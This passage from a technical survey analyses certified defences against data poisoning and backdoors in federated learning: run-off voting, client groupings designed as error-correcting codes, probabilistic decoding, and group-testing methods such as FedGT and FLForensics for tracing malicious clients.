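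Hashing a fixed user ID meets this condition, but *CARVY-FL* does not. It clusters the updates of all clients at once, so one malicious client can change every group. For example, suppose clients a₁, a₂ and a₃ have one type of data and b₁, b₂ and b₃ another. Without shuffling, the server forms the groups {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and {a₃, b₃}. If a₁ turns malicious and sends an update that looks like those of the b clients, the clusters become {a₂, a₃} and {a₁, b₁, b₂, b₃}, and the server forms {a₂, a₁}, {a₃, b₁}, {b₂} and {b₃}. The last two groups contain only honest clients, but their models are trained without the first type of data.

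A malicious client might also send an extreme update that shifts the clusters, moving honest clients from one to another. The failed trials on Fashion-MNIST show that the clustering can go wrong even without an attack.

Under Gosch and colleagues' theorem, if one poisoned item can change up to d_h parts, the number of tolerated items falls by a factor of d_h. If one client can change all 20 groups, the theorem certifies nothing, even when the vote is unanimous.

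The published figures are therefore not certificates against clients that are malicious from the start. *CARVY-FL* acknowledges that attackers may influence which cluster they are assigned to, but it calculates certified accuracy from training without attackers and treats the groups as given. The calculation covers every placement of the attackers in those groups, but not the groups that would have formed if the attackers had sent different updates.

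The published figures hold if all clients are honest during grouping and some turn malicious afterwards. In that case, certified accuracy on the MNIST test set is above 80% against five malicious clients. If k attackers take part in the grouping, they still belong to at most k of the resulting groups, so their later updates can change at most k votes. But they may already have made the honest groups less accurate, and the published figures do not account for that damage.

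A server could keep the mixed groups and the proof by grouping clients according to information they cannot change. For example, a hospital network may know which members treat mainly children and which treat mainly older patients. If it assigns them to groups from a fixed list before training, no update can affect the grouping, and the proof for FLCert-D applies unchanged.

Gosch and colleagues separate trusted from untrusted data in a similar way. They classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. When an attacker can change only the labels, the server splits the labels into parts but lets every model use all the nodes' features and links. With 80 parts on the Cora-ML dataset, each model had so few labels that the vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. Their method fills in missing labels with predictions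 based on that part's own labels and the trusted data. This makes the models more accurate without letting a poisoned label in one part affect another part.

### A run-off between the two leading labels

The server can also increase the vote margin without changing the groups. In an ordinary vote, a model that votes for "truck" does not affect the margin between "car" and "bird", although its internal scores also rank those two labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores in a second round. All models first vote as usual, and the two labels with the most votes go into a run-off. Each model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

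Suppose 21 models give "car" 9 votes, "bird" 6, "truck" 4 and "ship" 2, and "car" wins ties. The ordinary margin of 3 certifies the prediction against one corrupted model. In a run-off between "car" and "bird", five of the six models that chose "truck" or "ship" prefer "car", so "car" wins by 14 to 7. An attacker would have to corrupt four models to change that result.

The attacker has two other options, so a certificate must cover these as well:

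- The attacker can keep "car" out of the run-off by getting two other labels ahead of it in the first round. This also takes four corrupted models here. For example, two switch from "car" to "bird" and two to "truck", which leaves "car" with 5 votes, "bird" with 8 and "truck" with 6.
- The attacker can get a different rival into the run-off. "Truck" needs only two switched votes to overtake "bird". But if "car" would also beat "truck" by 14 to 7, the attacker still needs four corrupted models to win the run-off.

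If "car" is even further ahead of "ship", every successful attack needs at least four corrupted models, so the prediction tolerates three, compared with one under an ordinary vote. Rezaei and colleagues use dynamic programming to calculate the fewest corrupted models needed to eliminate the winner in the first round, building up the answer from smaller vote gaps. They base the certificate on whichever of all the attacks needs the fewest corrupted models.

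A run-off can be used with separate parts or with Finite Aggregation. On MNIST with 500 changed records and d = 16, it raised the certified accuracy of Finite Aggregation from 32.0% to 36.8%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 separate parts, a run-off did better than Finite Aggregation with d = 32 when the attacker could make 15 or more changes, and it needed a thirty-second of the training. In a similar comparison with 250 parts and d = 16, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor for the run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation.

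The run-off can slightly reduce accuracy when there is no attack, because it also counts votes from models whose first prediction was neither finalist. It therefore helps most when the attacker can make many changes.

Rezaei and colleagues report much larger gains when they also train several models on each part with different random seeds and average their scores. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 20 changed records, certified accuracy was 27.5% with 16 seeds and 47.6% with 32, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with d = 32. Most of this gain comes from the averaging, since the run-off adds at most 3.7 points. The jump between 16 and 32 seeds is surprising, because the same increase on GTSRB with 50 parts and 20 changed records raised certified accuracy by less than half a point. The CIFAR-10 figure therefore needs independent confirmation.

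### Applying the designs to clients

Finite Aggregation and hash bagging protect against malicious clients if the server hashes user IDs instead of records, as FLCert-D does. The next table shows the overhead for 100 clients in groups of five, assuming the server divides a fixed list of clients evenly.

| Design | Group models | Models each client helps to train | Certificate against malicious clients |
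|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Finite Aggregation with d = 5 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Hash bagging with two hash functions | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| *CARVY-FL* | 20 | 1, plus one epoch for the grouping | Only if all clients are honest during grouping |
| Separate groups with a run-off | 20 | 1 | Yes |

The run-off and the collective certificate require nothing extra from the clients, because the server applies them after training. The run-off uses each model's scores, which the server has if it holds the group models. Rezaei and colleagues leave open how to certify a run-off among randomly drawn groups.

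Finite Aggregation is harder for clients than for a central server with many processors. With d = 32, a phone would have to take part in 32 training runs and keep them separate, so that no group's model influences another's.

A fixed list of clients has an advantage over a collection of records because a malicious client must stay in the groups already assigned to its ID, whereas an attacker who can insert records can choose the most damaging hash values. The server can therefore search for the most damaging set of k actual clients. With 100 clients, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, but an integer programme can usually find the worst one without checking each set.

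This exact search can also certify more than the formula for Finite Aggregation. The earlier design has eight blocks of clients and a model for every pair of blocks, so each block helps train 7 of the 28 models. If two blocks turn malicious, the formula gives 14 corrupted models, which allows for a tie even when all the models agreed beforehand. But one model uses both blocks, so only 13 are corrupted and the original label wins 15 votes to 13.

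## Choosing groups as a code

A majority vote counts how many models chose each label, but not which ones. When groups overlap, the server can learn from which models chose each label, because a malicious client can corrupt only the models it helps to train. If three models give a suspicious answer and no client helped to train all three, a single malicious client cannot have corrupted all of them.

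In January 2021, Qiao and colleagues used this idea to build a framework for choosing groups. They attribute the low accuracy of earlier voting methods to how little data each model uses, and they treat choosing groups as designing a code. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Similarly, the overlaps between groups let the server work out which answers are wrong.

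### The code matrix

The code is a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each model and a column for each client. An entry is 1 if the client helps to train the model. Here are two ways to train three models with six clients:

| Model | Separate groups | Random groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

With separate groups, every column contains exactly one 1. With random groups, every row contains r ones, but the number of ones varies from column to column. Here the fourth client helps train all three models and the fifth helps train none.

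The Boolean sum of several columns has a 1 in every row where at least one of them has a 1. If the columns belong to the malicious clients, their Boolean sum marks the models whose groups included at least one attacker.

### Two assumptions about the backdoor

The proof for a majority vote holds however the marked models behave. Qiao and colleagues make two assumptions about them. The first, independence, is that a backdoor enters every model trained on any attacker's data, whoever else is in the group. The second, determinism, is that a backdoored model always assigns an input with the trigger to the same target label.

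Suppose the input is the car with the white square and the target is "bird". If every clean model predicts "car", the two assumptions determine all the outputs. The models marked by the Boolean sum predict "bird" and the others predict "car". The server can use these outputs to identify how the models split, but not which label is correct.

### Detection, correction and tracking

In a detection code, no Boolean sum of up to k columns is all ones, so whichever k clients are malicious, at least one model trains without any of them. That model predicts "car" while the corrupted ones predict "bird", and the disagreement reveals the attack.

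A correction code also lets the server recover the true label. It requires that no Boolean sum of up to k columns be the exact opposite of another, with ones and zeros exchanged. Otherwise, one set of attackers could turn a car into a "bird" and another could turn a bird into a "car", and the server would see the same outputs in both cases. "Up to k" includes the case of no attackers, whose sum is all zeros, so every correction code is also a detection code.

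In a tracking code, different sets of up to k clients have different Boolean sums, so the server can identify the attackers once it has determined which models are wrong. The server also needs the correction condition, because without it the server may be unable to determine which models those are.

If groups don't overlap, k attackers can corrupt any k models. Detecting the corruption then requires k + 1 groups, and correcting it requires 2k + 1, the same number a majority vote needs however ties are broken. Knowing which models gave each output, rather than just the vote counts, helps only when groups overlap.

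### Recovering the truth when two of three models are wrong

The smallest useful example has three clients and three models, each trained on two clients' data.

| Model | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose client 1 is malicious. Models A and B answer "bird" and model C answers "car", so a majority vote would be wrong. But if "bird" were correct, C would be the only corrupted model. The attacker would have to be client 2 or client 3, and each of them also helps train another model, which would then be corrupted too. So the answer must be "car", and the attacker must be client 1.

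The same argument works for the other two clients, so whenever the outputs split two to one, the minority output is correct. Each model uses two thirds of the data, whereas with a vote that must withstand one malicious client, each model has to use less than half.

### How many clients and models a code needs

Each model leaves out n − r clients, and it is clean only if all k attackers are among them. Detection therefore requires

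n ≥ k + r, or equivalently r/n ≤ 1 − k/n.

With 10 malicious clients among 100, each model could in principle use 90% of the data. A majority vote allows at most about 7%.

When n equals k + r, each model leaves out exactly k clients, so it is clean against only one set of k attackers. There are C(k + r, k) such sets, and each needs its own model. One model per set is also enough, so the smallest detection code for k + r clients has C(k + r, k) models.

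If r is at least 2, this code also meets the correction condition. For any two non-empty sets of attackers, some model trains on a client from each. Both Boolean sums have a 1 in that model's row, so they can't be opposites.

Qiao and colleagues construct the matrix recursively. Call it M(k, r) and consider the last client. The groups that include this client choose r − 1 members from the others, which gives the rows of M(k, r − 1) with a 1 added at the end. The groups that leave it out choose all r members from the others, which gives the rows of M(k − 1, r) with a 0 added. The row counts add up as in Pascal's triangle:

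C(k + r, k) = C(k + r − 1, k) + C(k + r − 1, k − 1).

The recursion starts from M(0, r), a single row of ones, and M(k, 0), a single row of zeros. For the three-client code, M(1, 1) has the rows 10 and 01. Adding a 1 to the end of each gives 101 (model B) and 011 (model C). M(0, 2) has the row 11, and adding a 0 to the end gives 110 (model A).

To handle more clients, the server can copy each column m times. Each original client then becomes a block of m clients that always train together. Since k attackers belong to at most k blocks, the guarantee still holds. Both n and r grow by a factor of m, so each model's share of the data stays the same.

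### Twelve clients and two attackers

With k = 2 and r = 2, the basic code has four clients and six models. Using each column three times extends the code to 12 clients, in four blocks of three called P, Q, R and S. The six models train on PQ, PR, PS, QR, QS and RS, so each uses half the data.

Suppose one attacker is in P and the other in Q. Only RS is clean, so five models answer "bird" and one answers "car". If "bird" were right, RS would be the only corrupted model. But an attacker in R would also have corrupted PR and QR, and one in S would have corrupted PS and QS. The server can therefore rule out "bird" and answer "car".

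If both attackers are in P, the outputs split three to three, with PQ, PR and PS answering "bird". If "bird" were right, the attackers would have to have caused the wrong answers of QR, QS and RS. At least one attacker would then be in Q or R, and would also have corrupted PQ or PR. So the answer is again "car".

Random groups would rarely do as well. If the server drew six random groups of six clients, on average 14 of the 66 possible pairs of attackers would reach every model. This average falls below one only with at least 17 groups.

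### Growth in the number of models

The number of models rises steeply with the number of attackers. In the next table, 10% of clients are assumed to be malicious and each model uses half the data. The basic code then has k = r and C(2k, k) models.

| Clients | Malicious clients | Models | Models each client helps to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 4 | 70 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 184,756 | 92,378 |

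Qiao and colleagues prove that their code is the smallest only when n = k + r. With more clients, the server may need fewer models if it does not keep fixed blocks of clients together.

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as covering designs. A covering design is a collection of subsets of equal size, called blocks, such that every set of t elements lies inside at least one block. For a detection code, the elements are the clients, t is k, and each block is the set of clients that one model leaves out. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) lists copying elements among the simple, well-known ways to build larger designs.

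The six models are the minimum for 20 clients and two attackers. Gordon and Stinson state in *Coverings* that the minimum number of blocks is exactly six whenever t is 2 and each block holds half the elements.

For 40 clients and four attackers, 70 models is well above the minimum. A table by Gordon and Stinson contains a covering design on 20 elements with 36 blocks of 10, in which every set of four elements lies in at least one block. Replacing each element with two clients gives a detection code for 40 clients with 36 models. The Schönheim bound, a standard lower bound for covering designs, shows that any such code needs at least 30 models.

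For 100 clients and ten attackers, the general bounds from Gordon and colleagues put the minimum number of models between 2,644 and about 40,500. The construction that uses 184,756 models is therefore larger than necessary.

These improved figures are for detection, but adding at most six more models also allows correction. With larger blocks, the six groups from the 12-client example put every pair of clients together in at least one group. Any two non-empty sets of attackers would therefore both corrupt at least one of the same models, so their sums cannot be opposites.

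Better designs cannot remove the exponential growth. A model that uses half the data is clean against at most one in 2^k of the possible sets of k attackers, so the server needs at least 2^k models. For ten attackers, it needs at least 1,024.

The code needs far fewer models if each model uses a smaller share of the data. Suppose 120 clients, ten of them malicious, form 12 blocks, and the server trains a model on every pair of blocks. This takes only 66 models, and each uses a sixth of the data, more than twice the share possible with a vote. For a consortium with more than a few attackers, such a code is more realistic than one in which each model uses half the data.

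### The cost of identifying attackers

The tracking condition comes from group testing, a method for finding a few defective items by testing them in batches. A test is positive if its batch contains at least one defective item, just as a model is corrupted if its group contains at least one attacker. A matrix is k-separable if different sets of up to k columns have different Boolean sums. *Group Testing* (2019) explains that identification cannot be guaranteed without separability, because two sets with the same sum produce the same test results.

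Finding the one set that fits can require searching through many combinations. The search is easy under a stricter condition, that the matrix is k-disjunct, meaning no column is contained in the Boolean sum of k others. Every honest client then helped train at least one clean model, so the server can clear everyone who helped train a clean model, and the remaining clients are the attackers. *Combinatorial Group Testing in Presence of Deletions* (2023) states that such a procedure runs in time proportional to the number of tests times the number of items.

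The basic code for k + r clients is k-disjunct. Even if k clients are malicious, one model is trained only on the r honest clients, so the server can clear them all. Copying columns removes this property for individual clients. In the 12-client example, the server can tell that block P contains an attacker, but not which of its three members it is.

To track individual clients, the server needs a different column for each. *Almost Separable Matrices* (2014) discusses separable matrices whose number of rows is on the order of k² log n / log k. For ten attackers among 100 clients, this expression equals 200, although the true number may differ by a constant factor. That figure applies when groups can be any size. If each model must also use half the data, the lower bound of 2,644 still applies, so the data requirement takes many more rows than tracking does.

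*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) later applied group testing to federated learning with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. The server sees only the combined model of each overlapping group, uses these models to infer which clients are malicious, and trains the final model without them. Larger groups reveal less about each client but make attackers harder to identify.

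### When attackers break the pattern

In the three-client code, write 0 for "car" and 1 for "bird", and suppose models A, B and C output (1, 1, 0). Two different attacks fit:

- The truth is 0, and client 1 has backdoored both of its models, A and B.
- The truth is 1, and client 3 has corrupted C but left its other model, B, alone.

No decoder can be right in both cases, because it receives the same outputs in both. The independence assumption rules out the second attack, so the server returns 0. If client 3 is the attacker, that answer is wrong, and the server also identifies the honest client 1 as the attacker. The attacker corrupted only one model, and a simple majority vote would have been right.

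Two attackers can exploit the 12-client code in a similar way. Suppose one is in P and the other in Q, and each contributes too few poisoned pictures to plant the backdoor alone. Model PQ, which trains on both contributions, predicts "bird", while the other five models correctly predict "car". Under the two assumptions, the only explanation for this pattern is that the truth is "bird" and the attackers are in R and S. The server therefore outputs "bird", even though five of the six models are correct.

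The guarantee of a correction code is therefore conditional on how the attackers behave, unlike the certificate for a vote.

There is still a reasonable case for the assumptions. If a backdoor is a side task, as Qiao and colleagues describe it, honest clients' data do little to contradict it, so it should matter little which honest clients are in the group. An attacker who wants the trigger to work reliably also has a reason to make the backdoor strong in every model.

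How easily a malicious client can attack one model and spare another depends on who trains the models. Qiao and colleagues describe malicious users who upload poisoned data. If a server collects each client's data once and trains every model itself, the same poisoned pictures enter all of that client's models, so client 3 has no direct way to attack C and spare B. In federated averaging, each client sends separate updates to each group. Client 3 can then poison one model and train the other honestly, so it needs no special skill to carry out the attack in the counterexample.

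Even with uploaded data, the assumptions hold only approximately. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, data-tampering attacks failed on some triggered images even when the server used plain averaging. Lian, Zeng and Wang found that adding attackers with the same trigger made a backdoor more successful. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a backdoor works equally well whoever else is in the group.

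A good defence inside the groups can make the code less effective. If the server uses Krum or another robust rule to train each model, the rule may remove the backdoor from model B but not from model C. This leaves fewer corrupted models, but they no longer form one of the patterns the code is designed to recognise.

### Codes that withstand any attack

The server can drop both assumptions if it uses a stronger code. Suppose attackers may corrupt any of the models they help to train, in any way, while all clean models still give the true label. By a short argument of our own, the server can then recover the true label if and only if the detection condition holds for 2k columns instead of k.

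To decode, the server checks, for each label, whether some set of at most k clients includes a member of every group whose model disagrees with that label. The true label always passes, because every model that disagrees with it has an attacker in its group. No false label can pass. If one did, its set of clients and the attackers would together number at most 2k, so at least one model would have been trained without any of them. That model would have to agree with both labels, which is impossible.

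The condition is also necessary. Suppose two sets of k clients together reach every model. If the truth is "car", the first set can make all its models output "bird". If the truth is "bird", the second set can make the remaining models output "car". The outputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which answer is true.

The three-client code fails this test for one attacker, because any two clients together contribute to all three models. A code with four clients and one model for each pair passes. If client 1 turns all three of its models to "bird", the vote is tied at three each. The three models that predict "bird" all include client 1, so one attacker could account for them and "car" passes. The three that predict "car" were trained on clients 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. No client is in all three pairs, so "bird" fails.

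With five clients and a model for every group of three, one attacker can corrupt six of the ten models, and the server can still recover the correct answer. Each model uses 60% of the data. In general, with n clients, k attackers and groups of r clients, this kind of code requires n ≥ 2k + r, so each model can use at most 1 − 2k/n of the data.

The stronger guarantee needs many more models. When each model uses half the data, the known design for 20 clients uses 36 models to protect against two arbitrary attackers, while six are enough under the assumptions of Qiao and colleagues. For 40 clients and four attackers, the Schönheim bound gives a minimum of 818 models. For 100 clients and ten attackers, a simple count of the sets of clients each model can protect against gives a minimum of more than 11 million.

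This decoding rule also requires every clean model to give the same answer, whereas a vote needs only a large enough margin. Suppose client 1 again corrupts its three models in the four-client code, and the clean model trained on clients 3 and 4 mistakes the car for a bird. No single client contributed to all four models that answer "bird", so "car" fails. Both models that still answer "car" include client 2, so "bird" passes. Because of one ordinary mistake, the server outputs "bird" and flags client 2, which is honest, as the suspect.

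## Decoding noisy predictions and tracing attackers

Models often make the ordinary mistakes that cause an ideal code to give wrong results. If six models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least one is wrong on 47% of images. The wrong answer may also be a third label, such as "truck", that fits no pattern in the code. Qiao and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic decoder, which compares all possible explanations of the outputs and returns the most probable label.

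### How the decoder weighs explanations

The server first runs every group model on clean validation images with known labels. For model i, it records cᵢ(l, j), the share of images of class l that the model assigns to class j. These shares form the model's confusion matrix. The server also has to choose three quantities that describe the attacker:

- A is the probability that an attack is under way.
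- S is the probability that a backdoor works in a model whose group includes an attacker.
- Q(a) is the probability that there are a attackers.

An explanation consists of a true label l and either no attack or a set X of attackers with a target label t. Suppose there are L classes, all equally likely to be the true label or the target, and the N models output y₁, …, y_N. Without an attack, the probability of the explanation together with these outputs is

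((1 − A) / L) × c₁(l, y₁) × … × c_N(l, y_N).

With an attack by the clients in X, it is

(A / L²) × Q(|X|) / C(n, |X|) × f₁ × … × f_N.

If model i's group has no member of X, fᵢ equals cᵢ(l, yᵢ). Otherwise, fᵢ is S + (1 − S)cᵢ(l, yᵢ) when the model outputs the target and (1 − S)cᵢ(l, yᵢ) when it does not. This assumes that when a backdoor fails, the model predicts as if its group had no member of X. The server adds the probabilities of all explanations with the same true label and outputs the label with the largest total.

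### Five votes to one

The 12-client code from the previous section has four blocks of three clients (P, Q, R and S) and six models, each trained on two blocks. Suppose model RS predicts "car" and the other five predict "bird". An ideal decoder returns "car", because only attackers in both P and Q could have produced this pattern. But the picture may instead show a bird that RS has misclassified.

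To compare the two explanations, suppose there are ten classes, the chance of an attack is 50%, backdoors always work, and an attack is equally likely to involve one client or two. Suppose also that each clean model is right 90% of the time and mistakes a bird for a car 1% of the time.

| Factor | Car, with attackers in P and Q | Bird, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or no attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
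| True label, and target if any | 1/10 × 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Two attackers, one in P and one in Q | 0.5 × 9/66 | – |
| Outputs of the clean models | 0.9 | 0.9⁵ × 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00031 | 0.00030 |

The two leading explanations are almost equally likely, and all others are far less likely. Qiao and colleagues give the same five-to-one split as their example of an ambiguous pattern. Because of this ambiguity, a code designed for two attackers may reliably withstand only one.

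A single attacker in P splits the models three to three, with PQ, PR and PS answering "bird". Without an attack, this split would require three models to make the same mistake. Under the same numbers, "car" is more than 14,000 times as probable as "bird".

The confusion matrices matter most when clients hold different data. Suppose only the clients in P have pictures of birds, and validation shows that QR, QS and RS each classify 30% of birds as cars. The three-to-three split could then occur without an attack, and "bird" becomes nearly twice as probable as "car". The true probability of "bird" may be even higher, because this calculation assumes the models err independently and so puts the chance of all three being wrong at 0.3³, or 0.027. If all three tend to misclassify the same unusual birds, that chance is closer to 0.3.

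### What the server has to know

Qiao and colleagues estimated the confusion matrices from 5,000 images, half of each dataset's test set. With about 500 images per class, an estimated error rate of 1% is based on about five misclassified images. A consortium that shares its data because good data are scarce may struggle to set aside a clean validation set of this size.

The choice of A strongly affects how the server decodes ambiguous patterns. Qiao and colleagues set it to 0.5, but triggered images may be much rarer in a deployed system. With A at 0.01, "bird" becomes 95 times as probable as "car" in the five-to-one example, so the server would give two real attackers the answer they want. Raising A, however, makes the server treat more ordinary errors as attacks.

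The computation also grows quickly, in proportion to nᵏNL². There are 299 sets to consider for 12 clients and up to three attackers, but about 19 trillion for 100 clients and up to ten attackers. When blocks of clients always train together, the server can avoid much of this work by adding up probabilities for blocks instead of individual clients.

### The correction experiments

Qiao and colleagues tested the decoder on MNIST with a small convolutional network and on CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet18. Up to three of the twelve clients were attackers. Each attacker put a random 3×3-pixel trigger on 5% of its data and relabelled those images as a randomly chosen class.

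In one setting, the images were distributed evenly among the clients. In three others, a Dirichlet distribution determined each client's mix of classes. Its parameter α controls how uneven the mix is. At α = 10 the clients are fairly similar, and at α = 0.1 most of a client's images come from a few classes.

The study used eight codes, six for correction and two for tracing. Two of the correction codes used separate groups and a majority vote. Two came from Qiao and colleagues' construction. One of these is the 12-client code above, which trains each model on half the data. The other is designed for four attackers, trains each model on a third of the data, and needs 15 models by the construction's formula. The last two used random groups of the same sizes, which Qiao and colleagues decoded both by majority vote and with the new decoder.

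Without an attack, separate groups were generally the least accurate because each model had so little data, and their disadvantage grew as the clients' data became more uneven. The decoder slightly reduced accuracy on clean images because it misclassified some ordinary errors as attacks.

A majority vote over the larger random groups did poorly under attack. The probabilistic decoder made the same groups more robust, but they remained weaker than the designed codes, especially when each model used half the data. Much of the improvement over a majority vote therefore comes from the decoder, and the choice of groups adds to it.

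The code for four attackers worked well against one, two and three. It lets each model train on more data than a vote would allow, because a vote that must withstand three attackers limits each model to at most about 21% of the clients, even with overlapping groups. The code for two attackers was reliable against only one. Its advantage over voting is smaller than it looks, since a vote among the five overlapping groups described earlier can certify against one attacker with 40% of the data per model, provided the models agree.

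### Naming the attackers

As in group testing, the server infers the attackers from the pattern of corrupted models, but the 12-client code identifies only their blocks. Three extra models are enough to trace a single attacker. The server numbers the clients in each block 1 to 3 and, for each number, trains a model without the four clients that have it. If client 2 of block P is the attacker, the original six models identify block P, and the only clean extra model is the one trained without the clients numbered 2. The method can fail with two attackers because client 1 of P and client 2 of Q corrupt the same models as client 2 of P and client 1 of Q.

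Qiao and colleagues generalise this by stacking two matrices. The upper one is a correction code for k attackers, and the lower one is a separable matrix, in which all Boolean sums of up to k columns differ. The combined matrix has both properties because adding rows cannot make different sums equal or invalidate a correction code. Every row of the lower matrix must also include at least r clients so that each model has enough data. Their example for eight clients and two attackers has four correction rows and seven tracing rows.

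Counting gives a lower limit on the number of rows. There are about 19.4 trillion sets of up to ten clients among 100, but 44 models have only 17.6 trillion possible patterns, so a separable matrix needs at least 45 rows. *Almost Separable Matrices* puts this counting bound on the order of k log(n/k), well below the k² log n / log k given earlier for separable matrices. Qiao and colleagues cite a lower bound of order k log n and typical constructions of order k² log n.

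Easy decoding needs a disjunct matrix, which is stricter still. Such a matrix must have at least 0.864(k + 1)² rows or n rows, whichever is smaller, according to a bound quoted in *Group Testing*. With ten attackers among 100 clients (k = 10, n = 100), the minimum is 100 rows, the same as testing every client separately, so overlapping groups save no tests at that scale.

*Group Testing* also describes designs that need far fewer tests if a small chance of error is acceptable. This chance is calculated by assuming that the positions of the defective items do not depend on the design. Attackers who know the groups could choose the clients whose pattern is hardest to decode, which is why the survey compares error-free testing to a contest with an adversary.

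The limit k counts only attackers who share a trigger. Two clients who work separately and use different triggers count as two one-client attacks. Given an image with one of the triggers, the server identifies only the client who used that trigger.

### How well tracing worked

The tracing experiments used 16 clients and evenly distributed data. One code was designed for a single attacker, with each model trained on at least 11 clients. The other was designed for two attackers, with each model trained on at least four. The table shows the average numbers, over ten runs, of attackers correctly named and honest clients wrongly accused.

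| Dataset | Attackers | Found, code for one | Wrongly accused, code for one | Found, code for two | Wrongly accused, code for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.36 | 0.36 |

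Within their design limits, both codes traced attackers almost perfectly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the code for two attackers did worse against one attacker than the simpler code, and nearly a third of the clients it identified as attackers were honest. Its smaller groups may have produced less accurate models, whose mistakes looked like an attack.

When there was more than one attacker, the code designed for one attacker still flagged a single client each time, usually an honest one. With three attackers on CIFAR-10, it flagged an attacker 20% of the time, compared with 19% for picking a client at random.

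The formula also favours small sets of suspects. Because it divides Q(a) equally among all sets of size a, each of the 16 single clients starts with 7.5 times the probability of any particular pair. To exclude clients on this evidence, an operator would need to combine results for many suspicious images. Combining them would still not help if the same pair of attackers always produced the pattern of one honest client.

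### What remains provable

The theorems about ideal codes hold exactly if clean models make no mistakes and attackers behave as assumed. No such theorem covers the probabilistic decoder, which returns the most probable label under a model of the attacker but does not guarantee that a prediction will stay the same for any given number of malicious clients.

The uncertainty in this guarantee includes S and Q, which depend on what the attackers do. If they use a weaker backdoor or poison only some of the models, the calculated probabilities will be wrong. The guarantee for random groups is also probabilistic, but its uncertainty comes from a random draw that the server controls.

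Suppose at most e clean models err on an input and the k attackers may do anything. By a short argument of our own, the server can still provably recover the true label if every set of 2k clients leaves at least 2e + 1 models unaffected. The server accepts a label if some set of at most k clients affects all but at most e of the models that disagree with it. The true label always passes because the attackers form such a set. If a false label also passed, at least 2e + 1 models would be unaffected by both labels' sets of clients. At most e of these models could disagree with each label, for a total of at most 2e. But every model must disagree with at least one of the two labels, so no false label can pass.

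For example, five clients with a model for each pair can withstand one attacker and one ordinary mistake, with each model using 40% of the data. However, the server cannot check e for an individual image. The certificate for a plain vote requires no assumption about e because it uses the observed margin.

Qiao and colleagues' experiments leave the main assumptions largely untested. The attackers did not adapt to the decoder. Because each model trained directly on batches of the clients' data, no attacker could send a poisoned update to one group and an honest update to another. The tests used at most 16 clients and fairly small image models.

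### Later work on tracing

Later research has focused more on tracing attackers than on coded prediction. Xhemrishi and colleagues also use a probabilistic decoder for the group tests in *FedGT*. Their main setup puts 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four and tests the groups in a single round. The server judges each group's combined model partly by its performance on 100 validation images.

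When five of the 15 clients relabelled horses as deer on CIFAR-10, the final model classified 38.4% of horses as deer without a defence. Removing the suspected attackers reduced this to 5.3%, although overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%. The decoding worked even though about 9% of the group tests on this dataset gave the wrong result. These results are for particular attacks and come with no robustness certificate.

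*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method that uses a single shared model instead of groups. It stores some of the clients' updates during training. After someone finds a triggered image that the model misclassifies, the server estimates how much each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong label.

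Honest clients with many examples of that label can also score high. The server therefore calculates a second score on a random input with the same label. Attackers tend to score high on the triggered image but low on the random one, and a clustering method uses this difference to separate them from honest clients.

With 20 attackers among 100 clients on CIFAR-10, FLForensics classified 98 to 100% of clients correctly under three attacks, using 15 gigabytes of stored updates and models. When each attacker poisoned its update in an average of only one round in five, the method missed 35% of the attackers, but the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues prove that the scores separate attackers from honest clients under assumptions about how each update changes the model's errors, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

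The FLForensics paper calls its method the first of its kind for federated learning, although Qiao and colleagues had proposed tracking codes three years earlier. Neither that paper nor the one by Xhemrishi and colleagues discusses those codes in its review of related work, which suggests that the coding approach has had little direct influence on later tracing methods.

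## Noise on the training data and the test input

Voting among groups guarantees robustness only for a fixed test input, so adding a backdoor trigger, such as a white square, to a clean photograph may still change the prediction. Randomised smoothing limits how much a small change to the photograph can affect the prediction, and the same argument applies to small changes to the training data.

### How noise protects a prediction

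Take an ordinary classifier f and a test picture x. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise ε to the picture and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

In practice, the server classifies many noisy copies of the picture and estimates these probabilities from the votes, using the same confidence bounds as for randomly drawn groups. With Gaussian noise, the server adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each pixel.

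Suppose f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of x as "car". If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. When δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions of noisy copies largely overlap. Since f gives a noisy copy the same label whichever distribution it comes from, the share of copies classified as "car" can change only as much as the distributions differ.

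Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If there are two classes and "car" has probability p before the shift, its probability afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

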